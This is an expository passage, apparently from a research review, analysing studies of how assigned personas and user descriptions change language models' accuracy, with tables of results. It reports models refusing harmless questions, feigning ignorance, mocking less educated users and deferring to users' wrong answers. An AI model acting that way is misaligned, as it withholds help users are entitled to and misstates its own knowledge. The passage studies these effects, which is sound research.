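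To exclude abstentions, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas on questions that the model had tried to answer under both. The gap between the able-bodied and disabled personas shrank, but other gaps remained. In their example, accuracy in college mathematics was 39% lower with a Donald Trump supporter persona than with a Barack Obama supporter persona. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test set has only 99 questions and the analysis used one prompt wording and one run. If the Obama supporter got 35 questions right, the Trump supporter got about 21, a difference of roughly two standard errors. This comparison is also one of about 120 combinations of persona pair and test set.

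A better example is the 27% drop between the same two personas on 250 questions about moral scenarios, averaged over all nine runs. Political personas rarely abstained, so most of that gap must come from wrong answers.

One remedy the study tried was adding a relevant occupation to the identity, as in "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. This greatly reduced the gap in the small set of cases tested. The word "historian" can't have supplied the missing facts, so the model must already have been able to give many of the correct answers with the original persona, though the study didn't test whether each one was reliably available. Telling the model not to refuse, not to stereotype, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human made little or no difference.

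Three other models showed the effect to different degrees, although Gupta and colleagues tested them with only one wording and one run. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy differed significantly from the human baseline for five of the twelve personas, and Llama 2's largest chat model did worse for ten. The November 2023 release of ChatGPT-3.5 was more affected than the earlier June release used in the main study.

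Later work on MMLU found almost no effect. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues assigned identities based on sex, ethnicity and migrant status to four models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared pairs of personas on 100 questions in each of 18 subjects. Five of the 720 comparisons were statistically significant, and two remained so after correction for multiple testing.

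At the usual 5% level, chance alone should produce about 36 significant results in 720 tests. The study found only five, which suggests that its tests were not very sensitive. It used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The exact form of the test can't reach significance with fewer than six such changes. So the study could easily have missed a loss of two or three points in a subject, but not a drop of a third.

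The two studies' findings differ less than their titles suggest. Gupta and colleagues also found no significant overall loss for the man and woman personas, and Sorokovikova and colleagues did not test disability or religion, the identities with the largest losses. Sorokovikova and colleagues also used a plain statement such as "You are a female", without telling the model to stay in character, and required it to reply with a single letter. Requiring a single letter makes the model less likely to explain that such a person couldn't know the answer. The newer models may also be better, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to them.

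### Errors in the persona's favour

When a model playing a Trump supporter abstains from answering, its behavior fits a stereotype about what such a person knows. A political identity also allows a more specific prediction, because it implies which wrong answers the character would like to be true. When people process information in a way that leads to the conclusion they want, psychologists call it motivated reasoning.

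Dash and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025). They gave models identities, such as a political affiliation or a gender, and had them judge whether headlines were true and interpret numerical evidence that agreed or conflicted with the persona's politics. They concluded that the identities biased the models much as motives bias people.

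Evidence of this kind is more informative than a general fall in accuracy. Suppose a model is given crime figures for cities with and without a ban on carrying guns. In one version, the figures show that crime fell under the ban. In the other, the column labels are swapped, so the same arithmetic shows that crime rose. The model reads both versions correctly 80% of the time, and is then told to be a supporter of gun control. The table gives invented results for two possible effects of that persona.

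| Invented accuracy | Neutral prompt | Persona interferes with reasoning | Persona favours one conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading suits the persona | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| Correct reading conflicts with the persona | 80% | 65% | 45% |
| Average | 80% | 65% | 65% |

The average falls by 15 points in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The useful measure is the gap between the two versions:

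Directional effect = (A_suits − A_conflicts)_persona − (A_suits − A_conflicts)_neutral

where A is accuracy. In the example, it is 0 for interference and 40 points for a persona that favours one conclusion. Subtracting the neutral gap removes any political lean the model already has. A persona with the opposite politics should reverse the effect, and because its prompt can be almost identical, each persona serves as the control for the other. Extra text or the effort of staying in character has no obvious way to produce errors that change sides with the persona's politics.

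A model that ignored the figures and always gave the persona's preferred conclusion would score 100% on one version and 0% on the other, so the 85% in the last column doesn't mean that the persona improved the model's arithmetic.

A persona can also have a directional effect when the model doesn't know the correct answer. A model that can't read such tables would score 50% on both versions under a neutral prompt, because it is guessing. A persona might then shift its guesses toward the answers that fit the persona's politics, producing scores of 90% on one version and 10% on the other. Those errors would come from a knowledge gap, so this test also needs questions the model is able to answer correctly.

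Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an overall score. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models different ideological personas and had them judge whether content was harmful. The overall scores barely changed, but on political content, the models were stricter about attacks on the persona's own side and more lenient about attacks on its opponents.

Attempts to induce motivated reasoning in language models do not always work. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models without assigning personas. They used cues that had shifted human opinions, such as a warning that participants would later have to justify their party affiliation. The models' average answers did not correlate strongly with those of human participants in any of the four studies. Many comparisons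 were impossible because models declined to answer too often, and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave too few answers in every study.

These results don't contradict those of Dash and colleagues. Pate and colleagues measured support for policies, which has no correct answer, and wanted to know how models behave without a persona. Their finding suggests that an explicit identity matters more than a hint of motive. However, they also added demographic descriptions for some of the models in one of the four studies, and report that the results supported the same conclusion. A model with a political identity may therefore be biased without closely resembling a human partisan.

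A political persona can also affect a model's internal processing, as well as its final answer. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements with no persona. They then applied the probes to the activations of models prompted to answer as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. On 360 contested statements about topics such as climate change and election integrity, the readings, taken before the model began to reply, shifted towards the persona's side.

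Kozlowski and colleagues labelled each contested statement by the political side they expected to endorse it, without establishing which statements were true. Their result therefore shows a political tilt in the probe's readings but doesn't measure any loss of accuracy. The tilt may also mean that a probe trained without a persona is unreliable once the model has one, the interpretation that most concerns the researchers.

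### When the prompt describes the user

A model may also respond to the user's identity. In a second experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues had the user state a sex, give an answer to an MMLU question and ask whether it was correct. Where the difference was significant, the models accepted the answer more often from a woman than from a man, including when it was wrong. The model's own role was the same in both cases, so the difference didn't come from asking it to play someone less knowledgeable.

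In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied user descriptions on a larger scale, testing six models on questions from five datasets with a sentence about the user placed before the question. In the system message, they told each model to be an objective question-answering assistant. Some descriptions suited the question, such as a trainee in biological rhythms asking about a pioneer of that field. They drew others at random from a public collection of invented people, so the same question might come from an aspiring shipbroker.

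Two of the datasets, PubMedQA and TriviaQA, are especially useful here. PubMedQA contains biomedical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, which the model has to answer without a list of options. The table gives results for three of the models.

| Accuracy (Akpinar and colleagues) | No description | Suited user | Random user |
|---|---|---|---|
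| PubMedQA, Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| PubMedQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| PubMedQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |
| TriviaQA, Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6% | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| TriviaQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 93.3% |

The largest relative loss was on PubMedQA, where a random description reduced Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy by 55%, from 40% to 18%. This is poor evidence that the model had better answers available, because guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time, and many of the correct baseline answers could have been lucky guesses. The score of 18% is also well below chance, which suggests that the model often didn't choose an option.

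The same model's result on TriviaQA is more convincing. It could not have scored 88% by guessing answers such as the name of a river, so it must have had most of the correct answers available. Adding a random description of the user reduced its correct answers by a net 272 out of 986 questions. Descriptions that suited the question lowered its score by only two points. They are a rough control because they add a similar amount of text about a user, but they can also help the model by hinting at the topic.

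The other five models lost little or no accuracy on TriviaQA, so this large loss is specific to an older model. But all six lost accuracy on PubMedQA. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 14.5% when the user was described as accepting claims without checking, and to 16.0% when the user was described as doubting everything.

To see what went wrong, Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 pairs of answers. Each pair contained a model's answers to the same question, one without a user description and one with a random description. One author worked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label recurring features. In 868 cases, the model claimed not to know the answer. In 229, it withheld knowledge because of the user's presumed intentions, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. A case could have several labels, so these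 counts may overlap.

In each sampled pair, exactly one answer was correct, either the one given with the description or the one given without it. The paper doesn't report how often it was the one without, but the accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. Over all datasets and models, random descriptions turned about 1,000 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If the 2,000 sampled pairs are typical of all the pairs that differed, the answer without the description was correct in between half and three quarters of them.

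The 868 claims of ignorance are easier to classify. A claim not to know would normally count as wrong, and each pair contains exactly one correct answer, so in nearly all of these cases the model presumably answered correctly without the description of the user. There may be exceptions, for example if the software that extracted answers read a disclaimer on PubMedQA as "maybe". One correct answer also doesn't establish that the model would give it reliably, particularly on PubMedQA.

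The coders found 35 cases in which a model took on the user's described identity as its own persona. In one, a user described as an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate, a gorge in Europe. The model correctly answered the Danube when it wasn't given the description, but when it was, it replied that, as an orthodontist, it knew about dentistry and couldn't help with geography.

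### Less education and weaker English

Users' writing may reveal how much schooling they have had or that English isn't their first language. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put short biographies of users before questions from TruthfulQA and from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B four times on each question. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users described as non-native English speakers.

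To isolate the effect of education, the researchers wrote two pairs of biographies with similar language and identical hobbies. One pair described users from the United States, and the other described users from Iran.

| SciQ accuracy (Poole-Dayan and colleagues) | No biography | US, more education | US, less education | Iran, more education | Iran, less education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
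| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's result for the two Iranian users comes close to meeting all three conditions for choosing a worse answer. The more educated user's biography is a good control because it is so similar, and it lowers accuracy by less than one point, compared with 26 points for the less educated user's. The correct answers were also mostly available. Claude's average error rate under the neutral prompt was 4.4%, so it can have been wrong at least half the time on at most about 9% of the questions with that prompt. It missed 31% of the questions for the less educated Iranian user, so at least two thirds of those misses were on questions it would usually have got right.

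The size of that drop depends on the particular biography. In another experiment, with different biographies of less educated Iranians, Claude scored about 80%. GPT-4's scores barely changed in the table, though in that other experiment it scored two or three points lower on SciQ for less educated users.

Llama's results don't support the idea that it specifically underperforms for less educated users. Its accuracy fell with all four biographies, and it fell further for the more educated American than for the less educated one. When the researchers instead described highly educated Americans with biographies adapted from real doctoral students, Llama scored 89% to 90%, slightly above its score without a biography. Two descriptions of the same kind of user produced scores more than 20 points apart, so something in the text other than education must have mattered a great deal. Comparing the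 original biographies only with a prompt that had none would have led the researchers to attribute the whole loss to the user.

Refusals account for part of Claude's losses. It refused to answer 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, averaged over both datasets, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Its accuracy fell by an average of about 11 points across the five biographies of such users with published scores. Even if Claude would have answered all the additional refused questions correctly, they would explain only about seven of those points, so the rest must come from wrong answers. This estimate is approximate because the refusal rate may cover a slightly different set of biographies.

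Claude sometimes told less educated users that it couldn't answer confidently given their background and didn't want to mislead them, but it answered the same question correctly for other users. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time, and some replies imitated broken English. It also refused to answer some of these users on topics such as anatomy, nuclear power and the September 11 attacks.

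Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible. If raters who know little about a topic prefer answers that match their own beliefs, a model could learn to give such users less accurate answers. The training text may also contain prejudice against people who speak English as a second language. The experiments don't test either explanation.

The online post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes a small experiment on Llama-2-13b-chat, another old model, that directly changed the model's estimate of the user's education. Earlier work had located a signal for the user's education in the model's activations. In each of 1,000 conversations, the user asked an arithmetic question, the chat history showed a correct reply from the model, and the user objected with a confident wrong answer. The experimenter then pushed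 the activations towards "educated" or "uneducated".

The model accepted the user's wrong answer 62% of the time without a push, 97% when pushed towards "educated" and 39% when pushed towards "uneducated". An equally large push in a random direction had no effect, so the changes came from the meaning of the signal and not just from the disturbance. The model gave worse answers to users it treated as educated, the reverse of what Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

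The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Representing the user as educated seems to make this model defer more, whether or not the user is right. When the experimenter reversed the roles and the user corrected a real mistake, the model accepted the correction 86% of the time without a push, 99.5% with a push towards "educated" and 64% with one towards "uneducated". Deferring to a knowledgeable user is often sensible, as a commenter on the post argued, but in these conversations the user gave no reasons and the model could have checked the sum. The correct answer was already in the conversation, so the experiment tests whether the model keeps an answer it has been given, much like tests that attribute a wrong hint to an authority.

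### False answers, feigned ignorance and refusals

Models give three kinds of bad reply in the studies of identities and user descriptions. In a false answer, the model asserts something untrue, such as the wrong total for a sum. In feigned ignorance, it claims not to know something it reliably answers under a neutral prompt. "Feigned" describes the mismatch between the two replies and doesn't imply an intention to deceive. In a refusal, the model declines to answer for another reason, such as that the question is improper or irrelevant to the user.

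False answers, feigned ignorance and open refusals are all unhelpful when the correct answer is available and the question is harmless. A false answer is the most damaging because the user may not notice it, whereas someone who gets no answer can ask again or look elsewhere. Feigned ignorance is more misleading than an open refusal, since the user may conclude that the model can't help. Akpinar and colleagues describe a user with a background in safecracking who asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli. The model openly refused to assist with illegal activities, so the user could see the misunderstanding.

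Claims of ignorance and refusals are not always failures. A claim of ignorance is honest if the model lacks the knowledge, and on a hard question it is better than a confident guess. A refusal can be right when the question is dangerous and the user has stated a harmful purpose, even if the model has the answer. Neither defence applies to the model that declined the hovercraft question because the user was a professional swimmer.

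When a model has been told to play a persona, a claim of ignorance is a statement about the character and may be an attempt to follow the prompt. "As a religious person, I don't know any physics" is still a bad reply, because being religious does not imply ignorance of physics. Refusals by experts in the wrong field are easier to defend as role-play, since a historian may well be unable to answer a question about quantum mechanics. A description of the user gives the model no character to play, so a model that says it lacks medical knowledge because the person asking is a retired charity worker is making a false statement about itself.

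Most of these studies mark all three kinds of reply as incorrect, which is reasonable for measuring how much a user loses but not for testing whether a persona makes false answers more likely. Gupta and colleagues counted abstentions separately, which shows that researchers can make this distinction with data they already collect.

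## Personas told to know little that still answer correctly

In the studies of social identities and user descriptions, models often claimed to lack knowledge they had. Researchers who want a model to play someone ignorant often have the opposite problem, because the character shows too much knowledge. *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a paper on simulating learners, calls this competence leakage. The simulated learner's ability depends on the model rather than the persona, different learners give similar answers, and they rarely make the mistakes real learners make. These cases limit the claim that personas make models choose worse answers, since a persona that doesn't suppress the model's knowledge reduces its accuracy little or not at all.

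### Fifth-graders who are almost never wrong

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on a reading test. The test had 750 questions about 156 short texts. There were 362 multiple-choice questions, 344 true-or-false questions, and 44 that asked for every correct option and gave no credit for a partly correct selection. For 668 of the questions, a reader only had to find information in the text. The others required combining facts from several places in it or judging it as a whole.

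Each model was prompted to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader, aged 10 or 11, who "may not always answer correctly". The prompt also included the text, so the model had the information it needed.

Balog and Bakken split the pupils into two groups, keeping each school class together. For each of the 1,198 pupils in the main group, a model answered the questions that pupil had answered, about 30 on average. The second group of pupils showed how much two sets of real children differ.

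| Who answered (Balog and Bakken) | Average accuracy | Divergence from the main group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils, main group | 68.7% | – |
| Pupils, second group | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 0.679 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

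The last column compares whole distributions of scores, not just averages. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as they overlap less. Random guessing came closer to the pupils than any model did, because its scores overlapped with those of weaker readers while the models' scores piled up near 100%.

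Part of this mismatch comes from the prompt, which described the same typical pupil 1,198 times. The real pupils ranged from weak readers to strong ones, so even a perfect imitation of one typical pupil would have produced too narrow a spread.

The word "typical" may also explain some of the high average. On the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, the share of pupils who answered correctly was most often between 70% and 80%, so the typical answer to such a question is the right one. A model that always gave the pupils' most common answer would score far above 68.7%. To match the pupils' average, it would have to give the less common, wrong answer in some attempts, which the prompt allowed but didn't clearly request.

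The models' few errors were also not much like the pupils' errors. The two groups of pupils mostly struggled with the same questions, with a correlation of 0.90 between their success rates on each question, but the correlation between models and pupils was only 0.24 to 0.33. Prompting two of the models entirely in Norwegian changed their accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points, so the language of the instructions doesn't explain their high scores.

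Balog and Bakken report no scores for the same models without the persona, so it is unknown whether the persona affected accuracy, or by how much. But because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the persona can have lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by at most 2.6 points on average and Gemini-3.7-Flash's by at most 1.5.

Limiting the model to a few notes brought its accuracy closer to the pupils' than asking it to act like a child did. The model read the text and wrote down at most four facts. The software then removed the text, and the model answered from its notes. Average accuracy came within 3 to 13 points of the pupils' average, depending on the model. In a check on two models, four facts drawn at random from a list of twelve did about as well as the four the model chose as most important, so the number of facts seems to matter more than which ones the model keeps. When the model instead received the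 question before choosing two facts, its accuracy remained 23 to 28 points away from the pupils'.

This memory limit takes away the information a model needs for the better answer, so the model isn't choosing a worse answer over a better one.

### Rating things the persona has never heard of

The reading test supplied the relevant facts in the prompt. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether a model playing a persona can hold back facts it learned in training. The paper focused on market research and opinion surveys, where a model may play thousands of respondents, including people who have never heard of the product.

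A rating in a survey has no correct answer that could expose the use of forbidden knowledge, so Lee and colleagues gave each real item an invented twin. They chose obscure items from six areas: supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. For psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, the twin was "Psyllyer humb". A model played a person with little knowledge of the area, and the prompt stated that this person had never heard of the item. It then rated the real item and the twin, in separate trials, on a scale from 1 to 7. The measure for each pair is

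d = rating of the real item − rating of its twin

A persona's general attitude to supplements, or a habit of giving middling scores, should affect both ratings equally and cancel out. If the model's knowledge of the real item did not affect its answers, d should be close to zero.

The models rated the 88 items with a favourable record, such as a supplement with documented benefits, an average of 0.32 points above their twins (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference was positive for each of the five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 tested, ranging from 0.19 to 0.41. The models rated 72 of the 88 items above their twins, so the result didn't depend on a handful of items.

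The personas responded differently when asked what they knew. In a smaller test with 24 real items and two of the five models, Lee and colleagues told the persona that it had never heard of an item and then asked whether it knew the item. In 192 answers, it never claimed to. Telling it this explicitly appears to matter, because models given only a general description of a person who knows little claimed to recognise 14% of the favourable items.

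The 90 items with an unfavourable record, such as chemicals with a documented hazard, showed two opposite results that nearly cancelled out, leaving an average difference of 0.08 points with an interval that included zero. Models rated real household chemicals and food additives 0.36 points below their twins when the question asked fairly directly about the documented problem ("how safe is this"). They rated real brands and civic organisations 0.44 points above their twins, but the question there was less direct ("how likely are you to buy from this company").

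Lee and colleagues suggest that two influences are at work. Familiarity raises the rating of anything the model recognises as real, whatever its record. Knowledge of the record raises the rating of good items and lowers that of bad ones. If each influence is equally strong for both kinds of item, then

familiarity = (d_favourable + d_unfavourable) / 2

content = (d_favourable − d_unfavourable) / 2

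For household chemicals, d was 0.29 for favourable items and −0.57 for unfavourable ones, which gives −0.14 for familiarity and 0.43 for content. For brands, d was 0.51 and 0.63, which gives 0.57 for familiarity and −0.06 for content. This suggests that the chemical ratings reflected the model's information about the chemicals, while the brand ratings reflected little more than that the company was real. The explanation is tentative because Lee and colleagues grouped the areas after seeing the overall result, and each area had its own question.

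Telling the model to play a persona that had never heard of the items does seem to have removed most of the effect of its knowledge. An expert persona, free to use what the model knew, rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones. For the uninformed persona, the difference after subtracting the twins' ratings was about 0.25 points over all six areas and 0.75 for household chemicals and food additives. The comparison is rough because the expert's figure has no correction for twins.

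It is less certain that the rest is leaked knowledge. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk still knows what a husk is, and may sensibly trust it more than a humb. So an ignorant person might also show a positive difference, and the study has no human ratings for comparison. The names clearly carry some hints. Models without a persona rated the twins of favourable items 0.79 points above the twins of unfavourable ones, although none of the twins was meant to refer to anything. The real names may carry stronger hints of the same kind.

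The matching had other weaknesses. The number of tokens in a name distinguished real items from invented ones slightly better than the researchers had intended, scoring 0.60 and 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Each real item had only one twin, so a single odd-sounding name could distort its result. To make sure the twins were unfamiliar, Lee and colleagues discarded 697 of 1,158 candidates because at least one tested model responded that it recognised them. This filter relied on the models' denials of recognition, which the study shows can't be fully trusted.

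### Knowledge that the persona denies

If this interpretation holds, a persona can change a model's claims about its knowledge while that knowledge still shapes its answers. A claim of ignorance is then poor evidence that the persona has made the knowledge inaccessible. To test whether a persona suppresses knowledge, researchers need to examine answers that depend on it.

The model kept almost all of its correct answers under the fifth-grader persona, so that test showed little or no shift towards worse ones. The ratings in the other study have no correct answers, so they can't show a loss of accuracy. They do show that suppression can be partial, because the model's opinion moved most of the way towards that of someone who knows nothing.

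In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) found a similar mismatch with facts that were in the prompt but hidden from the character. In one scene, a game character who doesn't speak Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted how often the character named the twin's object or place from how often it named its own scene's.

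Across 11 open models, this net rate was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech it couldn't hear. Yet ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes when Zhang asked them, out of character, whether the character could understand the foreign speech. One character said it couldn't understand a word but mentioned an envelope and a parking lot in the same reply.

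Most of the strongest commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had net rates of at most one point, and they still reported nearly everything the character was allowed to know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a net rate of 26 points for foreign speech on its lowest reasoning setting, but only 3 points with more reasoning. So some models can keep knowledge out of a character's answers, though this can depend on details of the prompt. Changing the system prompt, character description, scene layout and question together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's net rate for unheard speech from 0 to 21 points.

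For open models, the reliable fix was again to remove the information from the prompt. When the prompt described only what the character could observe, the net rate fell to zero.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that base models and instruction-tuned models both struggle to "unknow" things. They say base models can reproduce many typical human mistakes, but make them less often than people do. They present this as a remaining problem and don't measure it. In the mixture-of-speakers account, it would mean that giving more weight to an ignorant speaker doesn't lower accuracy much, because the model's version of that speaker is too accurate.

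### Why other low-knowledge personas cost more

The toddler and layperson personas tested by Basil and colleagues did lower accuracy in several models, on much harder questions. The results could differ because the models started out more or less confident, because the prompts called for mistakes more or less strongly, or because a reading test supplies the answer in its text.

The model's confidence could explain much of this, because the same shift in log-odds lowers the probability of a confident answer much less than that of an uncertain one. A shift that lowers a hard exam answer from 70% to 60% would lower an easy reading answer only from 98% to 97%. The fifth-grader persona could therefore shift the log-odds as much as the toddler persona and still leave accuracy almost unchanged. Neither study reports the measurements needed to check this, since one has no neutral baseline and the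 other reports averages over whole exams.

An older experiment suggests that a persona can lower even a high starting score. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from a US national assessment. The models answered with a neutral prompt and again as an average student in the relevant grade, using greedy decoding. The reading questions came with their passages, as in the Norwegian test. From each model's answers, Srivatsa and colleagues estimated the percentage of real students it would outperform. The table gives the results for five models on fourth-grade questions.

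| Percentile among fourth-graders (Srivatsa and colleagues) | Reading, neutral | Reading, persona | Maths, neutral | Maths, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Mini | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 97.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.7 | 61.8 | 89.0 | 44.7 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 99.9 | 24.5 | 99.8 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2 | 5.2 | 99.6 | 18.5 |

Without the persona, all five models scored higher than at least 98% of fourth-graders in reading. With it, two still did, while Qwen2.5-7B fell to about the level of random guessing (the 4th percentile on this test). Qwen may have been less confident in its correct answers, which greedy decoding would hide. But the first condition for choosing a worse answer, having a better one available, is at least roughly met, because guessing could not have produced such high scores on 101 reading questions.

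In the same results, the persona's effect seems to have depended more on which model was answering than on whether the text contained the answer. The passage supplied the information in reading but not in maths, yet o3-Mini and Llama held up in both subjects, and the other three models' percentiles fell sharply in both. LearnLM's fell further in reading. The two tests differ in other ways, though, and a change in percentile doesn't translate directly into a change in accuracy. Zhang's scenes also suggest that having the answer in the text isn't enough, since the commercial models withheld facts that were in the prompt.

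The text may also matter because it affects whether a correct answer fits the persona. A toddler who answers a PhD-level chemistry question correctly breaks character, but a ten-year-old can plausibly read a short passage and find a fact in it. To get that fact wrong convincingly, the model has to imitate a lapse of attention or understanding, and something has to prompt it to do so on that particular question.

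The best direct evidence concerns how strongly the prompt demands mistakes, and it comes from a further test by Balog and Bakken. They told two models to answer as a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. Llama-3.3-70B mostly did not follow this instruction and still scored about 96%. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within about seven points of the pupils' average, so its accuracy fell by at least 21 points from the 97.2% it scored as an ordinary fifth-grader. The texts and questions were the same for both personas, so neither the difficulty of the questions nor the presence of the answer in the text can explain the drop.

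Gemini could evidently answer correctly with a very similar prompt, so this is a fairly clear case of a model giving worse answers than it could. But the prompt set a target error rate, so the result is better evidence of the model obeying an instruction to make mistakes than of it playing a child. The mistakes were only slightly more childlike than before, as their correlation with the questions that pupils found hard rose from 0.29 to 0.34, far below the 0.90 between the two groups of pupils.

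Other prompts that specify failure also have large effects on some models. Srivatsa and colleagues tried three versions of their student persona, and the one that changed scores most told the model to consider whether an average student would get the question right and, if not, to give the most likely wrong answer. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026), the prompt listed the skills that a student lacked. On one of these skills, Claude got every question wrong, while GPT-4o still got 38% right.

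However, a prompt doesn't always have to demand mistakes to lower accuracy. The layperson prompt mentioned only a lack of special training, yet o4-mini did worse with it on GPQA. A plausible explanation is that a mild hint of ignorance can change an answer the model was unsure of, while a confident answer usually survives unless the prompt comes close to ordering an error. Even such an order can fail, as it did with Llama-3.3-70B, which still scored 96%.

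## Known answers lost when the prompt changes

Most of the experiments so far reported average scores, which don't show whether a model lost answers it had available. A more direct method is to find which questions the model can answer, then count errors only on those. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) did this with three open models. It distinguishes false answers a model gives because it lacks the fact from false answers it gives even though it answers correctly under a similar prompt.

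### Finding out what a model knows

The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Neither is multiple-choice, so lucky guesses are rare. The models were the base versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which had not been trained as assistants.

Each question came after three example questions with answers. The model answered once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Simhi and colleagues counted an answer as known if all six attempts contained the reference answer, word for word, within the first five tokens. They counted it as unknown if none did, and left out the roughly 5% of questions in between. For Llama, they counted 15,829 TriviaQA answers as known and 7,356 as unknown.

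They also varied the temperature, number of samples, answer length and solved examples on 1,000 questions. On average, two versions of the test gave the same label to 92% to 94% of the questions. The version without solved examples agreed least with the others, at about 80%.

### Four altered prompts

The models then answered each known question again with greedy decoding, under four kinds of altered prompt.

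The truthful setting adds an instruction to be accurate, such as "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact." It has ten versions, none of which mentions a character.

The persona setting consists of a request for help with some very hard questions, rewritten in the voices of ten characters, including a nervous grandmother and a bartender who wants the model to "mix me up some explanations". Each character is the person asking, and the model receives no identity, so this setting is closer to a user description than to a persona prompt.

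The Alice-Bob setting does give the model a role. Two students are taking a hard general-knowledge test, and Alice is "the smarter of the two". She asks the questions and Bob answers, so the model answers as the weaker student. Of the four settings, this is the closest to a low-knowledge persona, but the text also contains deliberate typing errors and a statement that two right answers out of four are enough to pass. Either could lower accuracy regardless of the role.

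The snowballing setting, which has no characters, puts three example questions with false answers before the actual question, for instance that the capital of France is Berlin.

| Errors on known answers (Simhi and colleagues, 2024) | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob | Snowballing | Persona minus truthful, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Gemma | 3.97% | 4.05% | 4.22% | 15.92% | +0.08 |
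| TriviaQA, Llama | 5.32% | 4.85% | 6.18% | 10.58% | −0.47 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 4.94% | 5.93% | 6.38% | 18.34% | +0.99 |
| Natural Questions, Gemma | 8.24% | 8.97% | 8.98% | 23.52% | +0.73 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 11.86% | 12.57% | 13.91% | 15.69% | +0.71 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 9.67% | 12.52% | 12.32% | 21.75% | +2.85 |

Models lost 4% to 13% of their known answers under the persona prompt, but most of this loss also appeared when the prompt simply told them to be truthful. In every row of the table, the truthful prompt produced at least 77% as many errors as the persona prompt, and for Llama on TriviaQA it produced more. For example, Llama's known answer for Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful.

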